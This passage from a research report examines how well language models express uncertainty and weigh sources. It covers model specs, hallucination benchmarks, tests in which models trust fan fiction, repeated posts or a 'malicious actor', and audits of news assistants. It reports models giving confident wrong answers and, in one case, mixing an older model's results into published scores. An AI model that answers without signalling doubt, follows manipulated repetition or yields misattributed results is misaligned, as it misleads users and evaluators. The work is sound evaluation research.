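The main drawback is the price. Wen and colleagues call untimed experts too expensive for large-scale training. They paid $3 for a correct three-minute judgement about a story. At that rate, a dataset the size of WebGPT's, with about 21,500 comparisons, would cost roughly $65,000. If three people spent 20 minutes on each comparison at the same pay per minute, it would cost about $1.3 million. Specialists such as doctors would charge more.

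Developers could save money by using careful raters only where quick ones are most likely to be wrong, for example on long answers with many citations. They could also have experts recheck a random sample of quick judgements to measure how much the quick raters favor confidence, length and citations. Raters should be able to say they can't tell which answer is right. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged their judges from reporting 50% confidence. Paying raters by a proper scoring rule would instead give them a reason to report their doubts accurately.

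## Tests of released models

Companies that make widely used models combine many training methods in proportions they don't publish. Outsiders can compare a company's stated goals with its models' behavior, but they can rarely trace a behavior to one training choice.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, a public document that it revises every few months. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first version, from 2024, included "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviors. That version ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

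The RLCR reward gives the same order. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.84 at 60%, "I don't know" at 0% confidence earns zero, and a wrong answer loses 0.36 at 60% and 0.81 at 90%. But a ranking doesn't specify how much worse one outcome is than the next, so a developer can't use it to decide how sure a model should be before it answers.

In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, the weakest level, while "Do not lie" ranked higher, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Users and developers can override guidelines, so a company that builds a sales assistant on an OpenAI model could tell it to leave out the caveats.

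OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a further update on August 18, 2026. It clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. Anthropic presents this more as part of an honest character than as a rule for particular answers.

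These documents state aims and do not describe current models. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow it, including on honesty and factuality. The tests can show that a model falls short of the Spec, but OpenAI wrote both the Spec and the tests.

Companies also publish system cards, which report how a new model did on safety tests and sometimes mention training methods. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it had given the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. It also reported that, with web access, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a 65% lower rate of factual errors than the older o3. But the card doesn't isolate the effect of that reward, so the improvement could have come from better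 searching, more knowledge or something else.

### How often current models guess

The recall test from Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers separately from abstentions, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 67 on the revised version. If anything, this comparison understates the progress, because the revision removed easy questions and lowered most models' scores.

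Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, answered about 24% of the questions wrongly on the earlier version of the test, according to figures from Artificial Analysis.

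Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, both from autumn 2026, have a hallucination rate of 4%, so they can't have answered more than 4% of all the questions wrongly. But they also answer fewer questions correctly, either because they lack the knowledge or because they decline to answer more often. The three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64) all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so neither Gemini model can have scored above 64, which means their accuracy is at most about 66%.

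Which kind of model is better depends on how serious an error would be. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an imaginary cautious model that has 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Imaginary cautious model | 60% | 1.6% | 58 | 55 | 46 |

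Fable 5.2 does better at a penalty of 1, but the cautious model already does better at a penalty of 3, which suits someone who needs to be 75% sure. A single ranking by net score doesn't show this reversal.

A low hallucination rate isn't impressive by itself either. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%. A model that small stores few obscure facts, so it probably reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question.

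Published questions can leak into training data, which would inflate scores. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so models don't seem to have memorised the public questions. But this check can't rule out that developers trained their models on similar questions, since that would raise both scores equally.

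### Ignoring sources that deserve no trust

A model that searches the web also has to decide which pages to use. In *The SMeL Test* (SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models ignore sources that no careful reader would rely on. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, imitating sources that ranged from Encyclopaedia Britannica to Reddit, 4chan and a fan fiction site. They gave the models each document's supposed source and instructed them to disregard untrustworthy sources.

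The researchers set three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document answered the question, so the correct answer was "I don't know". In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one gave slightly different figures. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary with both kinds of document available. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable document was from Britannica.

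| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fan fiction has the answer | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| The fan fiction contradicts Britannica | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Summary that should ignore the fan fiction | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

o3 nearly always chose Britannica's figure over the fan fiction's. But it also repeated the fan fiction's figure almost every time there was nothing better, and let the story into about half of its summaries. It could tell which of two sources was better but hardly ever treated a source as too poor to use.

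Every model could identify the better sources when the researchers asked, so ignorance about sources doesn't explain this. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction "is creative writing, not a factual source", but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern for confidence, in which models had useful information about their likely errors but didn't use it.

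The invented documents make the test better controlled but less realistic, and models occasionally treated the facts as possibly fictional. Ahdritz and Kleiman therefore also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of these and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24.0%, both higher than their average failure rates on the invented documents. Because the articles in each pair had similar styles, the higher failure rates suggest that models rely partly on a document's style.

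These results are also old. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 from ChatGPT. The reasoning models did better on contradictions, which suggests that newer models would do better at least on those.

### Repetition can outweigh credibility

Schuster and colleagues studied which sources 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters prefer. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and compared the probabilities of the two answers with and without source names. The sources were also invented, so the results couldn't depend on what a model had learned about a particular newspaper in training.

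All 13 models gave more weight to a claim with a source than to one without. Eleven gave government bodies and newspapers more weight than named individuals and social media users. All 13 also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

The researchers then put a government body against social media, which usually loses, and varied how the social media claim appeared.

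- When two different users each had their own copy of the table, the models' preference moved by an average of 34 percentage points compared with a single copy, and all of them now preferred the social media claim.
- When the same user's table appeared twice, the preference moved by 30 points and also reversed, although there was no new source.
- When one table carried both users' names, the preference moved by only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government's claim.

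So the models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim. This matters on the web, where many pages copy the same original. Anyone who can publish a claim in several places could push a model towards it.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but mostly not enough, and training worked better. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B so that its answers with a repeated table matched the original model's answers without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 78% when a government body disagreed with a social media user, even though the training had used only newspapers and individuals as sources.

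However, this method teaches the model to keep whatever preferences it already had, so a model that gives governments too much weight will continue to do so. The models also had to choose an answer immediately, without reasoning, and most of them rarely used the option to say that the question couldn't be answered.

### Reliable sources and popular ones

A model that prefers institutions could still judge individual outlets poorly. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) used 132 real news outlets that differed in reliability and popularity. Its reliability scores combined several existing sets of ratings, which broadly agreed, though people still dispute such ratings.

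Each trial began with a question that had a numerical answer, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. After the model answered, the researchers told it that a certain outlet had given a figure, and asked it for an answer again. The outlet's figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.

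The models barely distinguished between outlets. The size of a revision had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, so it is true but a little misleading to call the models "twice as sensitive to popularity as to reliability". These correlations may understate the effect, because a revision's size also depends heavily on the question. But when the researchers held the question and the claim fixed, models made the larger revision for the more reliable outlet only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

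Newer and larger models were better at rejecting false figures, but no better at weighing outlets by reliability. GPT-5 kept its answer in 92% of the trials where it had been right and the outlet was wrong, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can judge whether a figure is plausible by reasoning, but needs to have already learned which outlets are reliable.

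Lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. When the researchers told the models to rate each outlet before revising, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the established scores, so the models had some information about the outlets. The revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but only 0.09 with the established scores. The prompt therefore helped, and developers could easily add something like it, but the revisions still only partly followed the models' ratings.

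These results seem to conflict with the clear ranking in Schuster and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Schuster and colleagues compared broad types of sources in pairs, while Ashkinaze and colleagues gave the model a single outlet to weigh against its own answer. The SMeL results show a similar split. Models seem better at choosing between two sources than at deciding how much weight to give one.

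### When the prompt states how reliable a source is

If models don't know how reliable an outlet is, a search tool could tell them. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested whether models would use that information in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*. They asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages, then repeated the questions with a sentence attributing a wrong option to a source. The table shows how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that wrong option.

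| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

A low rate of switching to a source's wrong answers is not necessarily good. Suppose a question has ten options, the model's remaining confidence is spread evenly over the nine it didn't choose, and the source's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, when the source disagrees with the model, the model should keep its own answer only if its confidence is higher than the source's accuracy. A model that is 70% sure should therefore switch to the answer of a source that is right 90% of the time, even if that answer happens to be wrong.

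GPT-5.4 got only 46% of the questions right without hints, so it seems unlikely that it was more than 90% sure of nearly all the answers it kept. Gemma's switching rate at 90% may be closer to the ideal. Qwen's pattern is the hardest to defend, because it treated a source that is usually wrong the same as one that is usually right. Ravikiran and Vohra don't judge how much the models should have switched, because they didn't measure confidence and a model might reasonably doubt an unverified claim about a source. They turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the models may do better in normal use.

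Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models with a Bayesian reader directly. They left reasoning on and sampled up to 500 answers for each question and condition. If a source is right with probability *r* on a question with four options, and its errors are spread evenly, its suggestion should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

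The log-odds of an answer with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At *r* = 25% the source is no better than chance and Δ is zero. Below 25%, Δ is negative, because an endorsement from a source that does worse than chance counts against the answer.

The two models tested, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89. The shift increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

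Attributing the suggestion to the user's dog raised the suggested answer's log-odds by an average of at least 2, enough to raise its probability from 25% to about 71%. Attributing it to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.44, enough to go from 25% to about 34%. When a professor ruled out an answer, the models gave it a lower probability, so they weren't simply favoring any option the prompt mentioned. Both models are very small, though, and larger ones may not be swayed by a suggestion attributed to a dog.

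Some evidence suggests that current models discount weak sources. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of an everyday claim before and after giving them one new piece of information, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the estimate moved 2 to 9 percentage points less after hearsay. The models noticed the difference, but because the right discount is unknown, the result doesn't show that they weighed it well.

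### Audits of deployed assistants

These experiments give the model its sources, but a real assistant has to find them. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The journalists judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

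Sourcing was the most common problem. The journalists found serious sourcing failures, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The questions were all about news. The judges were journalists, and they had a stake in the outcome because their employers compete with AI assistants for an audience. But journalists are better placed than most people to notice when an assistant misrepresents their reporting.

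An earlier audit, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), also looked at whether assistants admit doubt. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. At least 119 of its wrong answers therefore came without a warning.

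Both audits tested products from 2025. The models behind those products have improved a great deal since, so the audits' figures are a baseline for later audits rather than current error rates.

### Why the cause in training stays hidden

Suppose an auditor finds that an assistant follows suggestions from worthless sources. It would be natural to blame preference training, but the finding alone can't show this. Guo and colleagues break a trained model's response to a hint into three parts:

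$$\Delta = A + B - C$$

*A* is how strongly the model responded before reward training. *B* is how much the training changed its answer to the prompt with the hint, and *C* is how much it changed its answer to the same question without the hint. A shift of 2 could come entirely from pretraining (*A* = 2, with *B* and *C* at zero) or entirely from the reward (*A* = 0, *B* = 1.7, *C* = −0.3), and testing only the finished model can't distinguish the two.

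The researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial task. When they rewarded it for following hints from an informative source and a useless one, it learned to follow both. They suggest this may explain the behavior of Qwen and Gemma, but they can't confirm it because they don't have those models' training details or intermediate versions. Outsiders know even less about how companies trained ChatGPT or Claude.

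Settings outside the model make inference harder still. OpenAI's release notes for 2026 list several changes that could affect an audit:

- In January, OpenAI changed the system prompt (hidden instructions that come before the user's message) to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.
- In the same month, it accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned on the "Extended" setting, and restored it in early February.
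- In March, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give better answers from web searches, with fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing".

OpenAI mainly changed the model's style in the March update, so an auditor who counted hedges before and after it might wrongly conclude that the model had become more confident. The model might also have hedged less because it had better search results. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 Thinking in January and again in February could have found a difference unrelated to training.

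Published results sometimes include answers from a model other than the one named. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 sent about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and the published scores combine both models' results. Fable 5.2's results on the recall test are labeled "Default Fallback", so some of its answers or refusals may also have come from another model.

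A high score can also mislead, because a model trained on questions like those in the test may only be recognising the format. The SMeL Test can use newly generated documents about new invented agencies, which prevents memorisation. But a developer could still train a model to distrust anything labelled as fan fiction, and that model could still believe a false press release. A fair test would need kinds of source that the developer hadn't anticipated.

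Developers could settle many of these questions by running the same test on a model before and after each stage of training, with no search tool or system prompt. OpenAI published a similar comparison of GPT-4's calibration in 2023, but it treated all of post-training as a single step.
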